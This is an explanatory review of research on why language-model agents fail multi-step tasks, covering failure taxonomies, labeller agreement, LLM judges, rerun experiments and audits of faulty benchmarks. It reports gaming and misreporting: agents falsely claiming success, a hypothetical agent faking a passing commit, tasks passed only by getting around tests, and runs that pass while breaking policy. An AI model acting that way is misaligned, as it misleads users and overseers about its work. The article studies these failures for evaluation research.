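# Why Language Model Agents Fail on Multi-Step Tasks: What Studies of Failed Runs Show

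## What is a failed agent run, and what is there to explain?

A language model agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task over many steps. The model receives the task and chooses an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file. It then receives the result and chooses the next action, until it marks the task as finished or reaches a limit. People use agents to fix software, gather information from the web, process documents and answer customers.

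Language model agents often fail at everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 such tasks, drawn from real user requests and each involving messy files and competing sources of data. The models made 53,100 attempts in total, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. A growing number of researchers try to explain such failures by reading the records of what the agents did. Developers want these explanations so that they know what to repair. The explanations also matter for safety, because an agent that could not do the task and an agent that was aiming at something else can produce the same failing result but need different remedies.

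### How an agent works and how a benchmark scores it

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software that gives it instructions, tools and memory, and runs the actions it chooses, is what researchers call the scaffold, or harness. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold, Terminus 2, whose only tool is a command-line session inside a sealed-off software environment. At each step, the model receives the current contents of the terminal and replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type and a field for whether the task is complete. The scaffold types the commands, and the next step begins.

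A run is one attempt at one task. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, commands and results. Nearly all research on why agents fail relies on trajectories. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. How much the scaffold matters varies. In ShellBench, the five scaffolds scored between 42.9% and 45.2%, and the choice of model made more difference.

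A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Terminal-Bench, a widely used one, consists of command-line jobs such as compiling code, configuring a system or training a small model. Each task has a written instruction, a software environment to work in, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task can be done. When the run ends, the tests check the final state of the environment, and the run passes if that state satisfies them. Researchers call this outcome-only scoring because the steps the agent took along the way do not earn or lose credit.

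Scoring only the outcome lets agents solve a task by any route and does not rely on their own reports of success. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. But this method records only whether each run passed or failed, which is not enough to determine why a run failed. Tests can also be wrong and fail good work, which is a separate problem.

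### What a pass rate leaves out

Averaging many pass-or-fail results into a pass rate does not show why the runs failed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each passed 40% of tasks under Terminus 2. The researchers traced 80% of Claude's failures, but only 58% of Gemini's, to errors in which the agent had the necessary information but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about fifty failed runs for each model, but a developer who saw only the pass rates would not know there was a gap.

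The overall pass rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes three possibilities when an attempt fails: most models fail the issue, the model fails many issues, or this particular attempt went badly. It includes a hypothetical example in which half the issues are hard, with a 10% chance of success, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The overall pass rate is 50%, the same as for an agent with a 50% chance on every issue. In the example, retrying after a failure works nine times out of ten on an easy issue but one time in ten on a hard one.

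Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that distinguishes these two agents. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successes when a task is run several times. The result is 1 if repeated runs of each task always end the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The agent in the invented world scores 0.64, and the agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. Rabanser and colleagues add that a pass rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of someone's files.

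What goes wrong also depends on the kind of task. In *From Features to Actions* (2026), the clearest predictor of failure in simulated airline customer service was the agent losing track of the current state. Runs with this error had a success rate 36 percentage points lower. On a set of web tasks, agents made bad tool choices only in failed runs. These are correlations, and a bad tool choice may itself have an earlier cause, but they can help a developer decide where to look for the problem.

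An agent can pass a task even when it works badly. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing runs of coding agents on how orderly the work was, partly by comparing each run with other passing runs of the same task. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress or skipped verification and still ended with working code. The percentage depends on where the cutoff is set, but under any cutoff the same flawed process can pass on one occasion and fail on the next.

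### One run, step by step

Zhao and colleagues print part of a run that shows how far a failure can be from its origin. The agent ran in Terminus 2 and used GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model since overtaken by several newer versions. The task involved building a website inside a git repository (a folder whose history the program git records) and committing the site (saving it to that history).

At step 2, before building anything, the agent ran a command to search for the repository and change to the folder that contains it. The terminal printed nothing, as it does when a change of folder succeeds, but the agent was still in the folder where it had started. The search may have found no repository, in which case the command falls back on the current folder without an error message.

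From then on, the agent worked in the wrong directory. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch (a separate line of work in git) and began on the site. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote the site's pages without seeing an error. At step 23 it ran the git command that collects finished files for saving, and git returned an error saying that the directory was not a git repository.

Zhao and colleagues place the lock-in at step 6, meaning that they saw no recovery after that point. They add that such a label describes what the agent did and does not prove that recovery was impossible. An agent that had checked its location at step 10 could presumably have started again in the right folder. Oddly, the printed run shows no output for the commands at step 6, although Git normally prints an error when used outside a repository. If an error did appear there, the agent overlooked it, and the first visible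 sign came 17 steps earlier than labeled.

### Symptom, decisive error, cause and report

Asked what went wrong in this run, four careful readers could give four different answers, all of them correct.

One could point to the symptom, which here is the message at step 23 or the failed tests at the end. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) define the final failure symptom as the mismatch with the task that becomes observable when the run fails, such as a wrong answer or an unmet requirement. They warn that it may be a late consequence of something much earlier. Some studies still sort runs by symptom because this takes the least interpretation. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents, puts each failed run into one of five classes: wrong output, unwanted changes elsewhere, too many steps,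 malformed actions in a loop, or an execution error. Wrong output was the largest class for the stronger models it tested. The website run would probably be classed as wrong output or an execution error, and neither label would help trace the failure back to step 2.

Another reader could name step 2 itself, as the decisive error. The most influential definition of that term comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. An error at step t of a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once the action at step t was replaced with a correct one and the later steps were adjusted to be correct as well, with everything before step t unchanged. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

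Taken literally, adjusting the later steps makes almost any mistake decisive, because everything after the repair is assumed to go well. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule and look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. The two rules can select different steps. In one run of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, Zhang and colleagues had marked a setback that the system overcame by handing the job from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues marked a later step, where an agent made up a file or its location. Such choices come up often, since they counted 295 separate failures in 44 failed runs of that system, nearly seven per run.

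Both rules lead to step 2 in the website run, which is partly why it is a clean example. Even so, the label depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the error. The experts who labelled the runs for Zhang and colleagues made that judgement by reading the records and did not rerun the system with the error fixed, so it also matters how well labellers agree.

The cause is the reason for the decisive error. Here the agent took an empty reply as proof that it had arrived, when one short command would have shown its location. That looks like a failure to check an assumption, but the model may instead have lacked technical knowledge of how its command behaves when the search finds nothing. The agent's commands are consistent with both explanations. Causes are therefore harder to establish than symptoms, and labeling one requires evidence from the agent's reasoning as well as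 its commands.

The last item is the report, which is what the agent tells the user at the end. The published part of the website run stops at step 23, but the agent could have ended by saying that it built the site and could not commit it, or by falsely saying that the site was finished and committed. Outcome-only scoring treats both endings as the same failure, but a user who got the false report would have no reason to check for the small repair that the honest one would have revealed.

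### Five causes and a separate question

Most of researchers' explanations for failed runs fall into five categories. The agent may lack the knowledge or skill the task requires (missing ability). It may fail to use a fact it found earlier in the run when that fact is needed (lost information). It may misunderstand or disregard what the user asked for (misread instructions). It may quit before finishing, or continue long after it should have stopped (stopping at the wrong time). It may report success when the task is not done (false reports of success).

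Failures can be grouped in other ways. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws six clusters from 27 papers. Five mostly follow the stage or setting of the work: calling tools, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, and safety. The sixth is faulty measurement, where the problem may not lie with the agent.

The five causes can overlap, and they are not all causes in quite the same sense. A false report of success usually comes after something has already gone wrong, but it counts as a cause because an agent that declares the task done stops working on it and leaves errors it could still have repaired. Several causes can also occur in sequence in a single run. An agent might forget a requirement it read forty steps earlier, skip the check that would have revealed the omission, stop, and report success. If a study allows only one label per run, its percentages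 depend partly on whether the label describes the first cause in the sequence or the last.

A failure under any of the five headings can look like a competence failure or a goal-related one. A competence failure is one that more knowledge or skill would have prevented. In a goal-related failure, the agent appears to aim at something other than what the user asked for, such as seeming to succeed. The website run looks like a competence failure, because every printed step makes sense for an agent that is trying to put the site in the repository but is mistaken about where it is.

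Suppose, though, that after step 23 the agent had created a new, empty repository around its misplaced files, committed them there and reported that the task was done. It might have misunderstood the error message and thought this was a proper fix, or it might have been trying to produce any commit that would pass a check. The commands and the failing score would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the reasoning the agent wrote down before it acted, or its behaviour on similar tasks where it had no reason to expect a check.

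## How do researchers sort failed runs by cause, and do they agree?

Researchers sort failed runs by reading the trajectories and giving each failure a label from a fixed list. They usually build the list from the runs, then check whether several people working separately choose the same labels. Small teams that have worked out the definitions together agree closely on what kind of failure occurred. Finding the step where a run went wrong is harder. On the best-known test, language models still name the wrong step more than half the time.

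### Building a list of causes

Most of these studies follow some version of grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers draw their categories from the material rather than from a hypothesis fixed in advance. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used it to produce MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. Barke and colleagues used it to produce nine categories that apply to both single agents and groups of agents.

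Researchers first choose which runs to study. Cemri and colleagues took about 150 runs from five systems, which they picked to differ in purpose and in how the agents interact. Barke and colleagues drew runs from three sources. In one of these, a simulated shop, GPT-4o attempted 115 customer-service tasks and failed 39.

How researchers collect runs affects every percentage they later calculate. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, gave one of their agents extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. Their collection is useful for testing error-finding tools, but it can't show how often agents break such rules in ordinary use. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a similar problem in a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of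 the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks the researchers had labelled. The first figure therefore isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks delivered this way.

Annotators then read each run and write a short, concrete note wherever something goes wrong, such as "told the customer the wrong number of shirts in stock". This step is called open coding, and the notes are not yet sorted into categories. In the study by Barke and colleagues, each note gave the step number, what happened and why, and the annotators marked every failure, including those the agent recovered from.

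Next, the annotators compare their notes and merge those that describe the same kind of mistake. The note about shirts and another about misreading a delivery date could both go under "misinterpretation of tool output". They continue until new runs stop revealing new kinds of failure, a point called saturation. Reaching saturation took each of the six experts in Cemri and colleagues' study more than 20 hours, partly because the average trajectory was over 15,000 lines long.

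Saturation applies only to the kind of runs sampled. When Barke and colleagues ran their own automatic labeller on 1,022 runs from the MAST collection, 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST, such as a failed connection or a block by a safety filter. Part of that gap is deliberate, since Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that better system design might prevent.

Finally, the researchers freeze the definitions and label the remaining runs without adding categories. Barke and colleagues kept 45 runs from other collections for this stage, to check whether the categories fit runs that were not used to develop them. Labelling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run.

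### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two labellers give the same answer. That share is misleading when a failure is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

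Suppose two people check 100 failed runs for one rare failure. Each finds it in 10 runs, but only five of those runs are the same. They agree on the five runs that both marked and the 85 that neither marked, or 90% of the total. By chance, both would say "yes" in 1% of runs (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say "no" in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Despite the 90% agreement, when one person marks the failure, the other marks it only half the time. If each had marked 50 runs instead of 10, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

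Cemri and colleagues tested their definitions in three rounds. In each round, three experts separately labelled five randomly chosen runs. Agreement in the first round, measured by kappa, was only 0.24. The experts discussed their disagreements, rewrote definitions, and added, merged or removed failure modes. Kappa was 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those two rounds, so it is based on ten runs. Each run required 14 yes-or-no judgements, so the ten runs provided more data than their number suggests, but a rare failure mode may have come up once or not at all.

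The figure shows that three people who had spent hours settling their differences could then apply the definitions consistently. A newcomer with only the written definitions might not do as well, because some of what the three worked out in discussion may not have been written down. A later check tested the definitions on two systems and two benchmarks that had played no part in building the taxonomy. Human labellers still reached an agreement score of 0.79 without any change to the definitions.

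Annotators can also agree on a label that doesn't identify the cause of a failure. For example, three people might all see that an agent skipped a check, even though the run would have failed with the check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Cemri and colleagues themselves report that verification failures are common in successful runs too.

Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, averaged over three pairs of annotators, on 30 runs. Agreement was lower in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), where four experts judged whether agents solving puzzles together had properly grounded what they told one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two annotators, was 0.398. Grounding is a matter of degree, while an invalid tool call either happened or did not, so a high kappa for one set of labels is weak evidence of agreement on another.

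### What the percentages count

Even if everyone agrees on the labels, the published shares depend on what the researchers count. Take ten invented runs, in which the first error is always the decisive one:

- In five runs, the agent loses a fact it needed and later falsely reports success.
- In three runs, it misreads the instructions, then loses a fact, and stops too early.
- In two runs, it misreads the instructions and then falsely reports success.

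| Label | Runs with this label anywhere | Runs where it is the decisive error | Runs where it is the final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Misread instructions | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Stopped too early | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| False report of success | 70% | 0% | 70% |

All three columns are correct. From the same ten runs, one researcher could report that lost information plays a part in 80% of failures, another could report that it is the decisive error in half of them, and a third might not mention it. The first column adds up to 230% because most runs have more than one label. Some studies instead divide by the total number of labels, here 23, which lowers the share for lost information from 80% to 35%.

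Some studies count one run under several causes. *MAD*, the published collection of runs labelled with MAST, records whether each of the 14 failure modes occurred in each run. One run of ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles of a software company, is marked "yes" for at least nine of them. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the MAST labels to conversations between small models. It found specification and design failures in 88.2% of conversations, coordination failures in 67.8% and verification or termination failures in 58.8%. These percentages add up to about 215% because one conversation can have more than one kind of failure.

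Deshpande and colleagues labelled every error they could find, 841 in 148 runs, including trivial ones such as printing the first 20 characters of a file list when the agent meant to print the first 20 entries. Barke and colleagues based their percentages on one decisive error per run, and WorldBench's five classes describe the final outcome. Percentages from these studies can't be compared without converting them to the same unit, and the published figures usually don't allow that.

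### What the categories describe

The studies also differ in what they classify. A customer-service agent might forget that it has already refunded part of an order and pay the customer too much.

*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, sorts failures by the skill the agent lacked. The team analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks and divided the failures into problems with planning and acting, with monitoring, and with evaluating the outcome. They then linked each type to skills such as state-tracking or self-correction. The forgotten refund would probably be a state-tracking problem. AgentErrorTaxonomy (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the part of the agent where they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It would class the forgotten refund as a memory error.

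Other researchers collect faults from bug reports and code changes in software repositories and sort them by component. They would record the refund mistake if a component was defective, such as the code that shortens long conversations, but not if the software worked as intended and the model overlooked the earlier refund. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* sorts research agents' errors into broader categories, system-level and task-level.

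These labels don't contradict each other. A list of missing skills is more useful to a developer who trains models, and a list of faulty components is more useful to one who maintains the scaffold. But failures labeled "memory" in one study may be the same as those labeled "state-tracking" in another.

### How well language models do the labelling

Reading thousands of runs by hand is too slow, so large studies use an LLM judge. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the trajectory, the definitions and a few labelled examples. The judge found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked (recall), and 83% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had marked (precision). It agreed with the experts on 94% of all judgements, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, recall fell to 62%, precision to 68% and kappa to 0.58.

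The 94% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers were probably "no". Together with a kappa of 0.77, it implies a chance agreement of about 74%, which suggests that only about 15% of the answers were "yes". A judge that never reported a failure would have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. The test also covered only the five runs from the third round, so precision and recall were probably calculated from a dozen or so actual failures. Cemri and colleagues then used this judge on their full collection of 1,642 runs. A larger collection reduces random error, but if the judge tends to overlook one kind of failure, it will undercount that kind no matter how many runs it reads.

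Identifying which agent made the decisive error, and at which step, is a different task. Zhang and colleagues tested it with Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussing the doubtful ones. GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole run at once. Its best result for the decisive step was only 14.2%, when it read the run one step at a time.

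Newer models do much better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of judges on 126 of the shorter Who&When runs, which came from automatically assembled systems. GPT-5.5 scored best, identifying the right step in 45.2% of them, against about 12% for random guessing. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces the dependencies between steps backwards, identified the right step in 46.0% of runs of this kind and 29.1% of the longer runs from a hand-built system. It identified the right agent in 68.0% of the shorter runs and 73.0% of the longer ones.

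TRAIL is a harder test because the judge must find every error in a run and give both its category and its location. The best model tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. No current-generation models were tested, so the score mainly shows how well models did when this research began.

High scores can also come from a shortcut. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always names the last step without reading anything, and it was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. The rule scored this well because in many failures the agent gives up without doing anything harmful, and the researchers by convention label the step where it gives up.

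To find out how many failures have a decisive step, researchers used simulated customer-service tasks in which the correct actions are known. They looked for the first change an agent made to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a step. The share was about 2% in the retail tasks and nearly 40% in the airline tasks. In those 66 failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance. The other failures have no clear step to blame, because the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped.

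### Checking each step against rules

Barke and colleagues tried to improve on a plain judge by collecting evidence for it first. Their tool, AgentRx, converts the trajectory to a standard format and has a language model write constraints, which are rules that a correct run should obey. Some constraints come from the tool descriptions and any company policy, and apply to every run. Others come from the task and what has happened in the run so far.

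Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test for whether the agent met it. In one example, the agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The constraint applies because the agent has just called the product tool, and the test is to count the available options in the tool's reply and compare the total with 11. Ordinary code can run this test, while a language model checks constraints that need interpretation.

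AgentRx logs every violation with its step number and the evidence. A judge then reads the trajectory, the log and, in some versions, a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category. It picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. The judge can disregard logged violations, since some are harmless.

In the simulated shop, a judge without AgentRx found the decisive step in 29.9% of failed runs, and one with AgentRx found it in 42.7%. Accuracy in identifying the failure category rose from 30.8% to 47.0%. Accuracy in finding the step rose by about ten percentage points on the 45 runs from other collections, four on the web and file tasks of Magentic-One, and two on Flash, an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services. These figures use the best of several versions of AgentRx for each source, which somewhat overstates its performance. The reported average improvement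 of 75% is relative, and it compares AgentRx with a method adapted from Who&When, not with the judge alone.

The extra evidence can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the agent in charge planned the rest of the task as if it had downloaded a PDF, when it had not. Human annotators identified this mistake as the cause of the failure, but the judge blamed a safety filter that blocked the system much later, at step 51.

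### Why the step is harder to find than the category

A judge naming the step has more options to choose from in a longer run, while a judge naming the category always has nine. This seems to explain much of the difference between step and category accuracy in Barke and colleagues' results. In Flash runs, which have a median of three steps, AgentRx identified the correct step 82.5% of the time and the correct category 65.9% of the time. In Magentic-One runs, which have a median of 33 steps, the figures were 36.4% for the step and 46.2% for the category. Zhang and colleagues found that step accuracy was close to zero in runs of 93 to 130 steps.

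A judge can also pick the wrong step and still name the right category. An agent that misreads one table may well misread the next, and a judge that picks the second mistake will get the category right despite missing the first. Scoring is similarly lenient when the judge has to name the responsible agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may speak many times in a run, and picking any of its turns counts as correct.

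On the hand-built system in Who&When, a GPT-4o judge that read whole runs named the exact step of the decisive error in about 4% of cases, but came within five steps of it in 43%. That may be good enough for a developer who plans to read that part of the log anyway, but it isn't good enough for a study that classifies decisive errors, because five steps away there may be a different kind of mistake.

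### Testing a cause by rerunning

An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can establish this by reading a record of the run, because a reader can't separate what caused the failure from what only happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the run to the point where the suspected error occurred, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

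*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is also described as counterfactual, but it has a language model predict the outcome of each correction without rerunning anything. It improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%. Who&When Pro, a successor to that dataset, replays the beginnings of successful runs and then inserts an error, which produced 12,326 labels. The inserted errors are known exactly, but they may not resemble those that agents make on their own.

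*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers the clearest test so far. It uses a simulated back office for an online shop, where every state can be restored exactly. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the run to just before that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they repeat the procedure with the agent's original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

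Agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any correction, so the researchers compared corrected runs with a placebo, in which they restarted failed runs at a random step and corrected nothing. The placebo runs succeeded 27.7% of the time. Across 62 failures, corrections from Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, raised the success rate 51.3 points above the paired placebo. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, but all 13 raised the success rate by at least 32 points, so a model can often find a correction that works.

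Canale and Soulis accept that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause of a failure. In one run of 44 steps, the agent paid out refunds but failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and most of these corrections worked five times out of five, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order it needed, which worked three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. A dataset that accepts only one step as the correct answer would mark one of these corrections wrong, even though both helped.

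*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at a given step and measures how far the range of outcomes shifts. This shows how much depended on that choice, without anyone having to supply the right one. So far, the method has been validated only on synthetic cases.

Rerunning also requires the restored run to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies were identical to the originals by every check, but 9 of the 24 continued differently from the live run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The final pass or fail result never changed, and a fixed program stood in for the agent, so it's not known how much this would distort a study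 of real agents. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether a restored run matches its original as a separate question, and does not take a good match as evidence that a repair would work.

A successful rerun is evidence that changing that step in that way made success more likely, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose badly. For example, a researcher could return the failed website run to step 2, have the agent check which folder it was in, and see whether it then finished the site. Success would show that the mistake at step 2 mattered, but it wouldn't show whether the agent lacked knowledge or merely failed to check. To find that out, the researcher would have to change something else, perhaps by explaining the command without telling the agent which folder it was in.

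## How often is the test at fault rather than the agent?

Studies of failure start with runs that a benchmark has marked as failed. If the mark is wrong, researchers may look for a mistake the agent didn't make. Audits suggest that faulty tasks account for under a tenth to about three fifths of recorded failures, depending on the benchmark and the model. These benchmarks also pass many runs in which the agent broke the rules, so a mistake that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones.

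### How acceptable work fails

Some tests check for things the instructions never mention. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, scores each fix with tests hidden from the agent and taken from the project's own repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the mathematics library SymPy in which the developers had fixed three bugs at once. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the bug they were told about and still failed.

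Other tests accept only one of several good solutions. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The task description doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

The reference answer can also be wrong. In tau-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and are graded by comparing the final database with the one the reference answer would produce. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the customer does neither, yet the reference answer includes a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

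A run can fail because the test environment breaks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which all 18 ordinary attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. The task's pass rate was 0%, the same as for a task that is too hard.

Simulated customers also cause problems, because they are language models and can end the conversation at the wrong moment. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines a tau-bench run in which the agent correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered a new booking for $186. The customer agreed but included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The run still passed, because the reference answer allowed no change to the database. The benchmark would have failed the agent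 for making the booking the customer had just confirmed.

### What the audits found

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the problems and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%. The remaining faulty problems had other faults.

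OpenAI found faults in about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those it audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. It did not audit the other 362. These percentages count problems rather than runs, and an agent can make a real mistake on a faulty problem, so they don't mean that 59.4% of the failed runs contained good work. An occasional success also doesn't show that a problem is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning took a parameter name the tests required from the software's release notes, which it had apparently seen in training.

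Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and shop task in tau-bench by hand. Besides wrong reference answers, they found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. The team corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions. Their scores imply the following failure rates:

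| Model | Airline failures, before and after | Reduction | Shop failures, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% → 21.1% | 61% | 22.9% → 18.6% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.7% → 27.9% | 43% | 26.7% → 17.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 50.7% → 41.5% | 18% | 35.7% → 33.1% | 7% |

Some of this reduction comes from clearer instructions, which make a task easier, rather than from better marking. Some of the original failures may also have been poor guesses that the agents could have avoided by asking the customer. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults had capped airline scores at roughly 70%. GPT-5 gained 33.6 points, slightly more than the 30 that removing such a cap would explain. Still, the airline *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, which draws on this audit, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.

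*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though the benchmark had gone through extensive human review before its release. One AI agent gathered evidence from task files, earlier runs and user complaints, a second classified the fault, and a third challenged that label and ran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided what to change. Some tasks had more than one problem. The instructions and tests disagreed in 57% of the faulty tasks. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. In 29%, the environment or its limits on time and memory were at fault.

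The researchers then ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. The ranking changed little. An agent that passed 60% of its attempts before the repairs would pass about 64.5% afterwards, according to a line fitted to the results, which would remove about 11% of its failures. Much of the change came from five tasks, whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team reports in the release note for the repaired version that no task remains unsolved.

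Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at tasks written for the next version, Terminal-Bench 3, including proposals that reviewers had rejected. Of the 639 tasks with scores, there were 125 that no agent had legitimately passed. The reference solution itself failed on 14 of these, infrastructure failures made up at least half of the failed attempts on 8, and 4 could be passed only by getting around the test. For another 21, there was too little evidence that a solution was possible. The other 78 may be genuinely hard, although only 25 of them had a reference solution that passed more than once.

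The share of faulty tasks varies widely between benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major faults in 77 of 225 tasks in Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark, but in none of the 114 telecom tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Automatic audits like this one can raise false alarms. Buchanan and colleagues found that only 57.1% of their own system's warnings matched the repairs the maintainers eventually made.

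Even with a sound test, the time limit can decide the result. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 68% with the Claude Code scaffold and 18% with Gemini CLI. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. Slowness is a real failure for a user in a hurry, but it is different from being unable to do the task.

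Researchers can remove some invalid runs before they start labelling. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of their 5,040 planned runs because they had ended abnormally, mainly through infrastructure problems. Runs that fail because of a hidden requirement are harder to filter out, since they look normal and end with a failed test. A labeller who trusts the test would probably conclude that the agent misread its instructions or lacked the skill.

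### Runs that pass despite broken rules

Cao and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a run passes the benchmark even though the agent violated the required procedure. They call such a run a "corrupt success". This differs from a false report of success, which occurs in runs that the benchmark marks as failed (Advani, 2026, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*).

They ran three models on tau-bench's airline and shop tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as judge, with access to the company policy, the expected result and the full conversation. It answered six yes-or-no questions about each run:

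- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about what it had done match its actions?
- Did it report data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's direct questions, or explain why not?

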